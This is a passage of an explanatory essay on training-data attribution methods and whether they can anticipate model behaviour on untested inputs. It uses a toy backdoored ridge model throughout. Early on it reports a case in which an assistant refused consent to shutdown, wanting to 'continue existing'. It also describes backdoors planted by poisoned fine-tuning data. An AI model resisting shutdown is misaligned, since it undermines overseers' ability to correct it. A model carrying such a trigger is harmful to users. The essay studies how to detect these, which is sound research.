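# Per-query training-data attribution and behaviour on inputs nobody has tested

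## What does training-data attribution compute, and in what senses could it be retrospective?

Training-data attribution is a family of methods for tracing a machine-learning model's outputs back to examples in its training data. The user picks an output, such as the label a model gave to a photograph or a sentence it wrote, and the method gives each training example a score that estimates how much it contributed. People have used these scores to find mislabelled or poisoned data, look for copied passages and choose training data for other models. Because the calculation starts from a chosen input, attribution has a reputation for explaining behaviour only in retrospect. Whether it deserves that reputation depends largely on what "in retrospect" means. If it does, attribution can help after an accident but gives no warning about situations that nobody has tested.

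### How a model learns from examples

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. A language model takes text as input and outputs a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. Changing the parameters changes these probabilities.

Training is the search for parameters that make the model do well on a set of examples. "Doing well" needs a number, and that number is the loss: the worse the output on an example, the higher the loss. For language models the usual choice is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that in fact came next, added up over the whole text. A token with a predicted probability of one half adds about 0.69 to the loss, and a token with a predicted probability of one in a hundred adds about 4.6. Write $z_1, \dots, z_n$ for the examples in the training set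 $S$, $\theta$ for the parameters and $L$ for the loss. The ideal result of training is then

$$\theta^*(S) = \arg\min_{\theta} \sum_{i=1}^{n} L(z_i; \theta),$$

that is, the parameters with the lowest total loss. The notation $\theta^*(S)$ is a reminder that the finished model depends on its data. A different training set would have produced a different model, and most attribution methods try to estimate what that other model would have done. Such a statement is a training-set counterfactual.

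Nobody can solve for these parameters directly in a large network, so training proceeds in small steps. At each step, the computer calculates the gradient of the loss, a list showing how quickly the loss changes as each parameter alone changes. It then shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. Training usually stops before it reaches any minimum. Any quantity that varies smoothly with the parameters also has a gradient, including the probability of a particular reply to a particular question. Many attribution methods compare the gradient of such a quantity with the gradient of the loss on each training example.

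Language models usually go through more than one round of this. Pretraining uses a very large amount of general text. Fine-tuning then continues on a smaller, more selective set, such as dialogues that show how an assistant should reply, or people's judgements about which of two replies is better. Either stage can leave behind behaviour that the developers did not intend. A backdoor is an especially awkward case. It is a learned behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular pattern, called the trigger. Suppose someone slips a few hundred examples into a fine-tuning set, each pairing a request that contains a certain odd phrase with a reply that contains insecure code. The resulting model may write secure code on every test its developers run, because none of their tests contains the phrase.

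### One query in, one score per training example out

Attribution methods differ greatly in their mathematics, but *TRAK* (Park, Georgiev and colleagues, 2023) gives one definition that covers them. An attribution method is a function $\tau(z, S)$ that takes an example of interest $z$ and the training set $S$ and returns $n$ real numbers, one for each training example. Each number measures how important that training example is to some model output $f(z; \theta^*(S))$. The user must also specify this output, which might be the loss on $z$, the model's score for one label, or the log-probability of one reply. The query consists of the input and the output measured on it. *Exploring Training Data Attribution under Limited Access Constraints* (Zhang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) adds the trained model, which is implicit in the shorter definition, as a further argument.

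For a spam filter trained on 10,000 emails, a query consists of one email and, say, the filter's probability that the email is spam. The method returns 10,000 scores, one for each training email. These scores are specific to the query and don't describe the filter as a whole, so a query about another email may return quite different ones.

*Which Influence Are We Estimating?* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) defines the influence of a training example as the behaviour measured at the query in a counterfactual model minus the same behaviour in the actual model. This difference has no definite value until someone chooses the behaviour to measure, the change to make to the training example (removing it or giving it a little more weight), and the procedure that produces the counterfactual model (retraining from scratch or making a small update to the existing parameters). Two methods that take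 the same inputs and return the same kind of output can therefore produce incompatible rankings without either being wrong.

Attribution can also target something broader than a single input. *Concept Influence* (2026) defines scores relative to a "behavior of interest", which can be the total loss over a test set. Behaviour-level queries go further and specify a trait, such as sycophancy, instead of an input.

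### The shutdown query

*Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse, Bae et al., 2023) applied influence functions to language models with up to 52 billion parameters, when the largest models in earlier work had 300 million. An influence function estimates how an output would change if one training example had slightly more weight. One of the paper's queries came from a conversation with an assistant that *Studying LLM Generalization through Influence Functions* (Grosse, 2023) calls an early prototype of Claude, Anthropic's AI assistant. A user told the assistant that the experiment was over and that the experimenters had to shut it down but needed its consent first. The assistant withheld consent, called the news unfortunate and expressed a preference to "continue existing and learning".

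The researchers wanted to know whether models stitch such replies together from pieces of training text or draw on something more general. They treated the user's message as the prompt and the assistant's reply as the completion. They then scored at least ten million 512-token passages of pretraining text by estimating how much one extra copy of each passage would raise the log-probability of the completion given the prompt. A score of 1 means that the extra copy multiplies the reply's probability by about 2.7. Among the eight queries whose scores they plotted for the largest model, no passage scored above 1 and very few scored above 0.1, so many texts each contribute a little to an answer and no single text accounts for it.

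The kind of text at the top of the list changed with the size of the model. For the smallest of the four models, with 810 million parameters, the top 20 passages all shared short strings of words with the query and little else. One was about Anglican bishops after the American Revolution. Another, about a failing government coalition in Israel, happened to contain the words "continue existing". At 52 billion parameters, the top passages resembled the query in theme and mostly no longer shared its wording. The first was a science fiction scene in which the computer Hal, apparently lonely, pleads with a human crew to stay. The next followed a man close to death in a desert. Anthropic's *Tracing model outputs to the training data* (2023) summarises the themes as survival instinct and humanlike emotions in AIs. The team also translated the exchange into Korean and Turkish and measured the influence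 of the same English passages on the translated reply. The passages had essentially no influence in the smallest model, but in the largest, according to Grosse, they had as much as on the English original.

Besides the two highlighted examples, the top-ten list for the 52-billion-parameter model includes a dispute over an unpaid bill for a truck and a polemic about American intelligence on jihadism, neither of which has an obvious connection to shutdown. The search also covered only a fraction of the pretraining text. More importantly, the reply came from a larger, fine-tuned assistant, while the four models under study had only been pretrained. The scores therefore bear on how a pretrained model could come to produce this kind of reply, but leave open why the assistant gave it. Later work also lowered confidence in the technique. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Do Influence Functions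 Work on Large Language Models?*, tested influence functions on several tasks and found that they performed poorly in most settings. The shutdown result is best read as a historical result from an early attempt at large-scale attribution, on models that are small by present standards.

### Three meanings of "retrospective"

Calling attribution retrospective might mean that it comes after training, after someone knows the input, or after someone has noticed the behaviour. People easily confuse these senses because all three are true in a typical investigation.

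Attribution usually comes after training, but this is more a habit than a requirement. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) uses "post-hoc" for methods that start from an already-trained model and leave its training unchanged. Zhang and colleagues instead computed scores on models that had not yet trained on the dataset in question. The scores were still informative across a range of tasks, so they could help in choosing data before an expensive training run. Scores can also guide later training. *DATE-LM* (Jiao, Pan and colleagues, 2025) includes training-data selection among the three main tasks in its benchmark of attribution methods, and the purpose of scoring existing data in that task is to decide what a model should learn from next.

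Attribution does require knowing the input. The function $\tau(z, S)$ has no value until someone supplies $z$. An influence function, for example, includes the gradient of the output on $z$ as a factor. *Scalable Data Attribution via Forward-Only Test-Time Inference* (2025) still runs the model on the input twice for each query, even though it moves most of the computation into the training phase. However, someone only has to be able to write the input down, so it can be invented rather than taken from a customer or a log of past conversations.

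Attribution can be computed before anyone has noticed the behaviour, although current practice can give the opposite impression. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) presents attribution as an auditing tool that might trace safety failures to specific content in the training data, and *Gradient Atoms* (2026) describes the standard approach as scoring individual documents "against a known behavior". But a language model gives some probability to any string of tokens, whether or not it would ever write that string, and this probability has a gradient like any other. In the shutdown study, the researchers took a refusal written by another system and estimated which passages made it more likely in four models, none of which had to produce it first. They could equally have scored a reply that consented.

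Grosse and colleagues ran queries about things that do not exist. One paired the prompt "The first President of the Republic of Astrobia was" with the completion "Zorald Pfaff". They also made up the training sentences and estimated the influence each would have. Rewordings that kept the order of the query scored about as high as an exact copy. Sentences that put the name first, such as "Zorald Pfaff was the first President of the Republic of Astrobia", scored much lower, and their remaining influence did not change when the researchers deleted everything except the name. The scores suggested that a model which learns a fact in one direction does not learn it in the other. The team had not yet checked this by training a model, but Grosse reports that other researchers then did. They fine-tuned GPT-3 on made-up relations in one order, tested it in the reverse order, and found likelihoods no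 different from chance. This effect is now known as the reversal curse.

So an invented query, about a completion that no model had given, supported a correct expectation about what models would fail to learn. One success is limited evidence. The researchers had already spotted the word-order pattern in the results for a query about George Washington, and they warned that influence functions might miss what full training can do. Still, the example shows that researchers can run an attribution query with only an input, before anyone has noticed the behaviour.

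### The argument in premises

The case against attribution as a source of warnings concerns unqueried inputs, which are inputs on which nobody has run the model or computed attributions.

1. Attribution scores depend on the input in the query.
2. Someone must therefore know the input before obtaining its scores.
3. Anticipating a model's behaviour on an input requires the scores for that input.
4. So nobody can use attribution to anticipate behaviour on unqueried inputs.

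The evidence supports Premise 1 and is against a single ranking of the training data that a user could compute once and apply to every query. *From Behavior to Provenance* (2026) examines models for tables of data whose pretraining tasks are synthetic, so the origin of each task is known. The experimenters kept the model and training data fixed, made the evaluation conditions steadily worse, for instance by deleting more values from the tables, and recomputed the scores each time. Attribution to training tasks of the matching kind changed in step with the severity, with a rank correlation of at least 0.63 over four or more levels. This shows where the scores concentrate, but not whether the data there causes the failure, a question the paper leaves to retraining. The ranking can also depend on which output is measured. Li and colleagues used a simple classifier of clothing images, small enough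 for exact calculation, and found that measuring the raw score for a label instead of the loss gave a significantly different ranking for the same queries.

Premise 2 follows, at least for individual scores. We can sometimes learn a lot about a function without evaluating it at every point, but whether such general knowledge would be enough to anticipate behaviour on untested inputs is a question about premise 3.

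Premise 3 is the disputed one. The backdoor makes it look plausible. When a query lacks the odd phrase, the poisoned examples may have contributed almost nothing to the output, so the scores give an investigator no reason to single them out. Nobody knows how to write the query that would point to them. Against the premise, the Astrobia scores supported an expectation that reached well beyond Astrobia, and an investigator might find the poisoned examples without starting from a query. For instance, *Gradient Atoms* looks for groups of training documents that push a model's parameters in a shared direction, without anyone naming a behaviour first.

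Taken literally, premise 3 is false, because attribution scores are not the only way to find out what a model will do. Anyone who has the input can run the model on it and see. The scores add information about which training data lay behind the output. A defender of the premise must therefore mean that attribution can help predict what a model will do on an input only through the scores for that input. The need for a query does not establish this narrower claim, and one successful forecast about word order does not refute it.

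## Where does the test input enter the calculation?

Every attribution score combines information about a training example with information about a query. If the part about the example depends only on training, an investigator can compute and inspect it before choosing a query. Influence functions and representer points both have such a part, while datamodels have much less of one. A two-parameter model is small enough to show the difference by hand.

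### A model with two parameters

The model takes an input with two features, $x = (x_1, x_2)$. The first feature, "ordinary", stands for the content of a normal request. The second, "trigger", stands for the odd phrase in a backdoor and is zero whenever the phrase is absent. The model multiplies each feature by a parameter and adds the results:

$$f(x; w) = w_1 x_1 + w_2 x_2 = w \cdot x.$$

The model has three training points. The input $(1,0)$ has the target 1 and the input $(2,0)$ has the target 2, so the model learns from these ordinary examples to return the ordinary feature unchanged. The third point, the trigger example, has the input $(0,1)$ and the target −3, and is the only one that contains the trigger.

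Ridge regression picks the parameters that minimise

$$R(w) = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_{i=1}^{3} (w \cdot x_i - y_i)^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}\|w\|^2.$$

The sum is the loss, where $y_i$ is the target of example $i$. The last term is a penalty, here of strength 1, that keeps the parameters closer to zero than the data alone would. The factors of $1/2$ simplify the derivatives. No training point has both features, so setting the gradient to zero gives a separate equation for each parameter, $6w_1 = 5$ and $2w_2 = -3$. The solution is $w = (5/6, -3/2)$.

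On the ordinary query $(1,0)$, the model returns $5/6$, slightly less than 1 because of the penalty. On the triggered query $(1,1)$, which is the same request with the phrase added, it returns $5/6 - 3/2 = -2/3$. A developer who tests only ordinary inputs will see outputs that are $1/6$ too low, but nothing that reveals the trigger.

The model is small enough that we can also retrain it without the trigger example, which gives the solution $w = (5/6, 0)$. The output on the ordinary query does not change, and the output on the triggered query rises from −2/3 to 5/6, a change of 1.5.

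### Influence functions and the parameter shift

Influence functions estimate that change without retraining. Statisticians developed them in the 1970s and 1980s, and *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) brought them to neural networks. The derivation takes a few lines.

Write $R(\theta)$ for the whole training objective and $\theta^*$ for the parameters that minimise it. Now give the example $z_i$ some extra weight $\epsilon$, so that $\epsilon = 1$ means one more copy and $\epsilon = -1$ means removal. The new parameters $\theta_\epsilon$ minimise $R(\theta) + \epsilon L(z_i; \theta)$. The gradient is zero at a minimum, so

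$$\nabla R(\theta_\epsilon) + \epsilon \nabla L(z_i; \theta_\epsilon) = 0.$$

Differentiating with respect to $\epsilon$ and then setting $\epsilon$ to zero gives

$$H \left.\frac{d\theta_\epsilon}{d\epsilon}\right|_{\epsilon=0} + \nabla L(z_i; \theta^*) = 0, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \left.\frac{d\theta_\epsilon}{d\epsilon}\right|_{\epsilon=0} = -H^{-1}\nabla L(z_i; \theta^*).$$

$H$ is the Hessian, a table of second derivatives that shows how quickly the gradient of $R$ changes as the parameters move. Its inverse converts a push on the parameters into the distance they move. A given push moves a parameter only a little if the rest of the training data tightly constrain it.

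Call the result $s_i$, the estimated parameter shift for example $i$. There is no query in it. The query comes in one step later, when the chain rule turns a change in the parameters into a change in an output:

$$\left.\frac{d f(q; \theta_\epsilon)}{d\epsilon}\right|_{\epsilon=0} = \nabla_\theta f(q; \theta^*)^\top s_i.$$

The score is the dot product of the query's gradient and the shift. This is why *Explaining Black Box Predictions and Unveiling Data Artifacts through Influence Functions* (2020) describes the scores as "defined for individual test instances". The shifts are the same for every query.

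In the ridge example, the Hessian has 6 and 2 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The gradient of the loss on the trigger example is $(0, 3/2)$, which gives a parameter shift of $(0, -3/4)$ for one extra copy and $(0, +3/4)$ for removal. For a linear model, the gradient of the output with respect to the parameters is the input. The estimated change from removal is therefore 0 for the ordinary query $(1,0)$, which is right, and 0.75 for the triggered query $(1,1)$, which is half the true value.

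The estimate is too small because it keeps the Hessian constant. In the trigger direction the Hessian is 2, with 1 coming from the trigger example and 1 from the penalty. Removing the example halves the Hessian, so the parameter moves twice as far as estimated. Park and colleagues give a standard correction for logistic regression, a simple kind of classifier. It divides the estimate by one minus the example's leverage, which is roughly the share of the Hessian in that direction that comes from the example. Here the leverage is 1/2, so the correction turns 0.75 into 1.5. Park and colleagues found that the correction made little difference in their experiments and left it out of their method. It matters most for an example with a feature that almost no other example shares, as might be the case for a rare trigger. The leverage depends only on the training data, so the correction also belongs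 to the fixed part.

The derivation assumes that training has reached a minimum and that the Hessian has an inverse. Large networks usually satisfy neither condition, and practitioners typically add a small constant to the Hessian's diagonal to make the calculation possible. This affects how much to trust the scores, but not where the query enters the calculation.

### Why the fixed part is rarely on file

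People who use influence functions seldom compute the shifts. They normally start from the query, multiply its gradient by the inverse Hessian, and then compare the result with the gradient of each training example. The answer is the same either way, since

$$\left(\nabla f(q)^\top H^{-1}\right)\nabla L(z_i) = \nabla f(q)^\top \left(H^{-1} \nabla L(z_i)\right).$$

Starting from the query takes one slow calculation with the Hessian, instead of one for every training example. But that calculation has to be repeated for each new query, and Hammoudeh and Lowd (2022) report in their survey, *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation*, that it can take several hours for a single test input. The method is therefore known for starting from the query partly because of the order in which people multiply the terms.

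Some of the work can be shared across queries. An explanatory blog post, *Influence functions*, points out that only the gradient of the measured property depends on the query, so the training gradients and the means of applying the inverse Hessian can be prepared beforehand. *Scalable Data Attribution via Forward-Only Test-Time Inference* also stores the parameter shifts themselves. For each chosen training example, the procedure continues training two copies of the trained model for a few hundred steps, one with slightly more weight on the example and one with slightly less. After enough steps, the gap between the copies' parameters is proportional to $H^{-1}\nabla L(z_i)$, with the usual small constant added to the Hessian. The score for a query is computed from the difference between the two copies' outputs on it.

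The demonstration used a network with 110,000 parameters that classifies handwritten digits. Storage would be a serious obstacle for larger models, because a shift has as many entries as the model has parameters. The largest model in the shutdown study would require storing 52 billion numbers for every passage of training text.

*MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) instead brings in the query at the start of the calculation. It drops the assumption that training ends at a minimum and calculates exactly how an infinitesimal change in each example's weight would have altered the finished model, through every step of training. The algorithm begins with the query's gradient at the final parameters and works backwards to the start of training, adding up each example's contribution. Each query takes three to five times as much compute as training the model. The sensitivity of every final parameter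 to every example's weight is the same for all queries, but starting from the query avoids building such a large table.

Li and colleagues write many of these methods in a single formula, which separates the ingredients more finely:

$$\text{score} = -\, s_B(q)^\top J_q \, \mathcal{R} \, J_{x_i}^\top \, s_\ell(z_i).$$

The formula is easiest to read from right to left. The term $s_\ell(z_i)$ is how the loss on the training example changes with the model's output there, and $J_{x_i}^\top$ converts this into a gradient on the parameters. The operator $\mathcal{R}$ describes how training turns that gradient into a change in the parameters. If $\mathcal{R}$ is the inverse Hessian, the formula gives influence functions. If it is a constant, the formula gives the effect of a single training step. The query enters only through the other two terms. $J_q$ is how the output on the query changes with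 the parameters, and $s_B(q)$ is how the behaviour being measured depends on that output.

This product is a first-order approximation. For a large change to the training data, Li and colleagues replace it with an integral along a path from the actual model to the counterfactual one, and the query's gradient can change along that path. The gradient stays constant in the ridge example because the output is a linear function of the parameters.

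TracIn, which Hammoudeh and Lowd also cover, multiplies the query's gradient by each training example's gradient at several points during training and adds up the products. The query may not be known during training, so the developer has to save copies of the model at those points. The fixed part is then this series of saved copies instead of a single shift.

### Representer points and their fixed weights

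Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2018), in *Representer Point Selection for Explaining Deep Neural Networks*, also start from the fact that the gradient is zero, but they rearrange the equation differently. For the ridge example it reads

$$\sum_{i=1}^{3}(w \cdot x_i - y_i)\,x_i + w = 0, \qquad \text{so} \qquad w = \sum_{i=1}^{3} \alpha_i x_i \quad \text{with} \quad \alpha_i = y_i - w \cdot x_i.$$

The parameters are a weighted sum of the training inputs, and the weight on each input is the error that remains there after training. Putting this sum into the model gives

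$$f(q) = \sum_{i=1}^{3} \alpha_i \,(x_i \cdot q).$$

The product $x_i \cdot q$ measures the similarity between a training input and the query. A function that compares two inputs this way is called a kernel. Yeh and colleagues call the whole term $\alpha_i (x_i \cdot q)$ a representer value, while Hammoudeh and Lowd use that name for the weight $\alpha_i$ alone.

The weights in the example are 1/6 for $(1,0)$, 1/3 for $(2,0)$ and −3/2 for the trigger example. On the ordinary query, the first two inputs have similarities of 1 and 2, so they contribute 1/6 and 2/3. The trigger example has a similarity of 0 and contributes nothing, so the total is 5/6. Adding the trigger to the query changes only the trigger example's similarity, from 0 to 1. That example then contributes −3/2, and the total is −2/3.

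For a neural network, Yeh and colleagues apply the same algebra to the last layer. The earlier layers turn each input into a list of numbers, its features, and the last layer combines these linearly into a score for each possible label. If training includes a penalty of strength $\lambda$ on the last layer's parameters and has reached a point where the gradient is zero, the scores are

$$\Phi(q) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \alpha_i \, (\mathbf{f}_i \cdot \mathbf{f}_q), \qquad \alpha_i = -\frac{1}{2\lambda n}\,\frac{\partial L(z_i)}{\partial \Phi(x_i)},$$

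where $\mathbf{f}_i$ and $\mathbf{f}_q$ are the features of the training example and the query. Each example has one weight per label. A positive weight means that similarity to the example raises the score for that label, and a negative weight means that similarity lowers it. If the network was trained without the penalty, Yeh and colleagues retrain the last layer with it until its outputs closely match the original ones. For an image classifier called VGG-16, the whole procedure took less than a minute.

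Training fixes every weight $\alpha_i$ before any query, so someone can rank the whole dataset by weight. Yeh and colleagues tested this on pictures of cars and horses. They flipped 40 percent of the labels, which lowered accuracy on new pictures to 55 percent, and then simulated a person checking the training pictures in order of the size of their weights. This found about as many wrong labels as a ranking by influence functions did, and correcting them gave the highest accuracy of the methods they compared.

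A query identifies the training examples that matter for one output. In another case, the network labelled an antelope as a deer. The training pictures with the most negative values showed antelopes alongside other animals, and their labels named the other animal. Nothing linked those training pictures to the mistake until someone supplied the misread picture.

The query sometimes has little effect on which training examples rank highest. Training examples with a large remaining error have large weights, and according to Hammoudeh and Lowd they can dominate the rankings so much that all test inputs of one class have nearly the same examples at the top. Influence functions have a related problem. In *RelatIF*, Barshan, Brunet and Dziugaite (2020) observe that the top-ranked examples are often outliers or mislabelled. They therefore judge an example's effect on one prediction relative to its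 effect on the whole model, which amounts to discounting the part of the effect that would be present for any query.

Looking only at the last layer can also miss some effects of the training data. Hammoudeh and Lowd cite experiments in which some attacks on the training data were clearly visible in the last layer and others only in the first, even though the network design and dataset were the same. The weights $\alpha_i$ describe how the last layer combines its features, but not how the earlier layers produce them.

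### Datamodels and the pool of retrained models

Ilyas, Park and colleagues (2022), in *Datamodels*, start from actual retraining. They draw many random subsets of the training data, train a model on each, run every model on the chosen input $q$ and record the outputs. They then fit a simple function that predicts the output from a list of ones and zeros showing which examples were in the subset:

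$$g_q(\mathbf{1}_{S'}) = \beta_0 + \sum_{i=1}^{n} \beta_i \,\mathbf{1}[z_i \in S'].$$

The coefficient $\beta_i$ is the attribution score, which estimates how much the output on $q$ changes when the subset includes example $i$. The fit minimises squared error plus a penalty that sets most coefficients to exactly zero, on the assumption that any one output depends on relatively few examples. The penalty's strength is chosen separately for each query.

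The ridge example has only eight possible training subsets, so we can train a model on each. The parameter $w_2$ is −3/2 in every model whose subset includes the trigger example and 0 in the others. $w_1$ is 0 when the subset contains neither ordinary point, 1/2 with only $(1,0)$, 4/5 with only $(2,0)$ and 5/6 with both. An ordinary least-squares fit to the models' outputs on $(1,0)$, without the extra penalty, gives coefficients of 4/15 for $(1,0)$, 17/30 for $(2,0)$ and 0 for the trigger example. For the query $(1,1)$, we run the same eight models on the new input and fit again. The trigger example's coefficient becomes −3/2, and the other two stay the same.

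The retrained models can be reused for new test inputs. Ilyas and colleagues trained 300,000 models on random halves of CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 50,000 small training pictures and 10,000 test pictures, and used them all to fit a datamodel for every picture in both sets. A new picture would need no further training, but it would have to go through all 300,000 models and then need its own regression with 50,000 coefficients.

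Until someone chooses what to measure, the pool holds only complete models, each of which will produce an output for any input. It has no number for any training example, and so nothing like the representer weights. A datamodel describes what the training procedure tends to produce, not one particular trained network, because two networks trained on the same data can differ by chance.

We can now compare the scores for the triggered query. In every case, a positive score means that including the example in the training set raises the output.

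| Training example | Representer value | Influence estimate | Datamodel coefficient | Actual effect on the full model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $(1,0) \to 1$ | 0.167 | 0.028 | 0.267 | 0.033 |
| $(2,0) \to 2$ | 0.667 | 0.111 | 0.567 | 0.333 |
| $(0,1) \to -3$ | −1.5 | −0.75 | −1.5 | −1.5 |

For the ordinary query, the first two rows would stay the same and every entry in the last row would be zero.

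The columns differ because they measure different things. A representer value is an example's share of the existing output, with no examples removed. If we remove $(1,0)$, the model fits $(2,0)$ less closely, so the weight on $(2,0)$ rises from 1/3 to 2/5. This increase makes up for most of the loss, and the output falls by only 0.033, although the example's share was 0.167. A datamodel coefficient averages an example's effect over many subsets, including some in which no other example could take its place. The trigger example has the same value in three columns because no other training point shares its feature.

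### TRAK and Bayesian influence functions

TRAK, from Park and colleagues, divides in the same way as influence functions but works in compressed form. It treats the trained network as if it were linear in its parameters and multiplies every gradient by a random matrix, which shortens a list of millions of entries to a manageable length $k$ while roughly preserving the similarities between gradients. For a single trained model the scores are

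$$\tau(q) = \phi(q)^\top \left[(\Phi^\top \Phi)^{-1}\Phi^\top \mathbf{Q}\right].$$

Here $\phi(q)$ is the query's compressed gradient, the rows of $\Phi$ are the compressed gradients of the training examples, and $\mathbf{Q}$ contains one minus the probability the model gives each training example's correct label. The expression inside the square brackets is a fixed table with one column per training example, and each column serves as the parameter shift. The full method averages over several models trained on random subsets, then moves every score towards zero by a set amount and deletes the smallest.

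Bayesian influence functions avoid the Hessian altogether. Kreer, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution*, take the trained model and let its parameters wander at random through nearby settings, favouring those with a low training loss. At each stop they record the loss on every training example and on every query. The influence of example $i$ on a measured quantity $\phi$ is

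$$\text{BIF}(z_i, \phi) = -\,\text{Cov}\left(L(z_i; \theta),\, \phi(\theta)\right),$$

where the covariance is positive if the two quantities tend to rise and fall together. If changes in the parameters that lower the loss on a training example also tend to lower the loss on the query, then more weight on that example should help with the query.

In the ridge example, we can compute the covariance exactly. If we sample the parameters with probability proportional to $e^{-R(w)}$, they have mean $(5/6, -3/2)$ and variances 1/6 and 1/2. The covariance between the trigger example's loss and the output is 0 for the ordinary query and 0.75 for the triggered one. These values match the influence-function scores, as expected, since Kreer and colleagues show that the classical formula is the leading term of theirs for models with an invertible Hessian.

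The sampled parameters and the training losses recorded at each sample do not depend on the query, which adds only its own losses at the same samples. In practice, Kreer and colleagues include the queries from the start, running them through the model together with the training examples at each sample. To score a query chosen later, they would need either to have saved all the sampled parameters or to repeat the run. In slides for a 2026 conference, they list the method's present limits as models of about 3 billion parameters and 50 million tokens of data.

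### What an investigator can see without a query

In the ridge example, the trigger example stands out before any test input is chosen. Its weight of −3/2 is more than four times the size of the next largest, and its parameter shift is almost seven times the next largest. Koh and Liang use a similar check that needs no test data. They treat each training example as its own query and estimate how much the loss on it would rise if it were removed. For the ridge model, the estimate is 1.125 for the trigger example, 0.074 for $(2,0)$ and 0.005 for $(1,0)$. Koh and Liang tested the check on a spam filter after flipping the labels of a random 10 percent of its 4,147 training emails. Checking the emails in order of this score uncovered the flipped labels faster than checking those with the highest loss first or checking at random.

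But an investigator can infer from the weight of −3/2 only that the model fits this example badly. A typing error or a rare but legitimate case could have produced the same weight. The signal can also fade as the backdoor gets stronger. If the training set held nine copies of the trigger example instead of one, $w_2$ would be −2.7, and the output on the triggered query would fall from −0.67 to −1.87. The model would fit each copy well, so each would have a weight of only −0.3, slightly smaller in size than the weight on the innocent point $(2,0)$, and no single copy would stand out.

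Ordinary queries do not help, because the trigger example's score on $(1,0)$ is zero by every method. The score is exactly zero only because the trigger example has no ordinary content, and a real poisoned example would probably contain an ordinary request as well. If the training point were $(1,1)$ with the target −2, its representer value on the ordinary query would be about −1.31, although removing it would raise that output by only 0.22. An investigator might well notice a value that large and look at the example, but still could not tell from the ordinary query's scores that the output drops to −0.69 when the trigger is present.

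In the linear example, we can interpret the fixed part without a query. The trigger example's shift is $(0, -3/4)$, so one more copy would lower the output on every input that contains the trigger, in proportion to how much of the trigger there is, and would leave all other inputs unchanged. We can predict this for infinitely many inputs because the model is linear and someone has labelled the second feature "trigger". In a neural network, we still need the query, because the effect of a shift on an input depends on the gradient at that input, which follows no simple pattern that a person could read off. The shift itself is a list of millions or billions of numbers, and the parameters they belong to have no names. TRAK's compressed version is shorter, but each of its entries is a random mixture of all the parameters.

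Even when a model's features have plain meanings, inspecting its parameters may not be enough to find a fault. Koh and Liang trained a model to predict whether diabetic patients would return to hospital within 30 days, using 20,000 patients and 127 features such as age and length of stay. The data included 24 children under ten, three of whom had returned. The researchers deleted 20 of the children who had not, so that three of the remaining four had returned, and the model then misclassified many children in the test set. The parameter for being a child did not stand out, because 14 other features had larger ones. The researchers then picked a misclassified child at random and computed how much each training patient influenced that child's prediction. The four children in the training data were 30 to 40 times as influential as the next most influential patients.

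## What do attribution scores predict?

Koh and Liang could see that their hospital model had misclassified a child just by running it. They used influence scores to trace the error to four children in the training data and to estimate how the prediction would change if those records were different or absent. Researchers can check such an estimate by retraining the model. But the estimate is about how changing the training data affects an input already tested, whereas a warning about deployment would have to predict how the existing model handles a new input.

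### A new training set or a new input

An output $f(q; \theta^*(S))$ depends on both the query $q$ and the training set $S$. A datamodel makes predictions only about changes to $S$, because it accepts nothing but a list of training examples. For the ordinary query $(1,0)$ in the ridge example, the whole function, including its constant term, is

$$g(\mathbf{1}_{S'}) = \tfrac{7}{60} + \tfrac{4}{15}\,[(1,0)] + \tfrac{17}{30}\,[(2,0)] + 0\,[\text{trigger}],$$

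where each square bracket is 1 if the subset contains that example and 0 if it does not. We can evaluate this for any of the eight possible training sets. For the full set it gives 0.95, not far from the true output of 0.83. But there is nowhere to enter the input $(1,1)$. Some simulators of training do accept new queries, but a datamodel needs a fresh fit for each one. By that point the investigator has the input, and could have run the original model on it and seen −2/3 directly.

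The field's vocabulary makes this easy to miss. When researchers report that datamodels predict outputs for "unseen" subsets, they mean training sets that the fitting procedure did not use. The test images are "held out" only from the classifier's training, and the investigator has all of them from the start.

Predictions about training sets can still help a developer decide which data to delete, or find out whether a decision depends on a handful of examples, which they can't do just by running the model.

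### The linear datamodeling score

Researchers usually grade these predictions with the linear datamodeling score, or LDS. For a single query, the calculation goes as follows.

1. Draw $m$ random subsets $S_1, \dots, S_m$ of the training data, all the same size.
2. Train a model on each subset and record its actual output on the query.
3. For each subset, add up the attribution scores of the examples in it. The sum is the predicted output.
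4. Rank the subsets by actual output and again by predicted output, and compute the correlation between the two rankings.

In symbols,

$$\text{LDS}(q) = \rho\left(\big[f(q;\theta^*(S_j))\big]_{j=1}^{m},\; \Big[\textstyle\sum_{i \in S_j} \tau(q,S)_i\Big]_{j=1}^{m}\right),$$

where $\rho$ is Spearman's rank correlation. It is 1 if the two orders agree completely, about 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. The published figure is normally an average over many queries.

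The ridge model is small enough to use every subset instead of a random sample. For the triggered query $(1,1)$, the influence estimates from the earlier comparison give these predictions:

| Training subset | Sum of influence scores | Actual output |
|---|---|---|
| trigger example only | −0.750 | −1.500 |
| $(1,0)$ and trigger example | −0.722 | −1.000 |
| $(2,0)$ and trigger example | −0.639 | −0.700 |
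| all three | −0.611 | −0.667 |
| none | 0 | 0 |
| $(1,0)$ only | 0.028 | 0.500 |
| $(2,0)$ only | 0.111 | 0.800 |
| $(1,0)$ and $(2,0)$ | 0.139 | 0.833 |

The two columns are in the same order, so the LDS is 1, even though some of the predictions are badly wrong in size. A high LDS means that a method ranks training sets well by the output they would give, but not necessarily that it predicts how much the outputs differ. The same influence function also has an LDS of 1 on the ordinary query $(1,0)$, where the trigger example's score is zero. A method can therefore have an LDS of 1 on every tested query even though its scores on those queries contain no information about what the trigger does.

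The retraining needed for the LDS takes a lot of computation, so researchers share the results. *Scaling Influence Functions in LLMs through Eigenbasis-Corrected One-Bit Gradient Projection* (2026) reuses the published losses from 100 training runs of GPT-2, a 2019 language model, each on half of a small text collection, WikiText-2. The paper also includes a more direct test, in which the experimenters delete the 50 to 300 highest-scoring blocks of text, retrain the model, and compare the result with deleting the same number of randomly chosen blocks.

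### Average models and particular models

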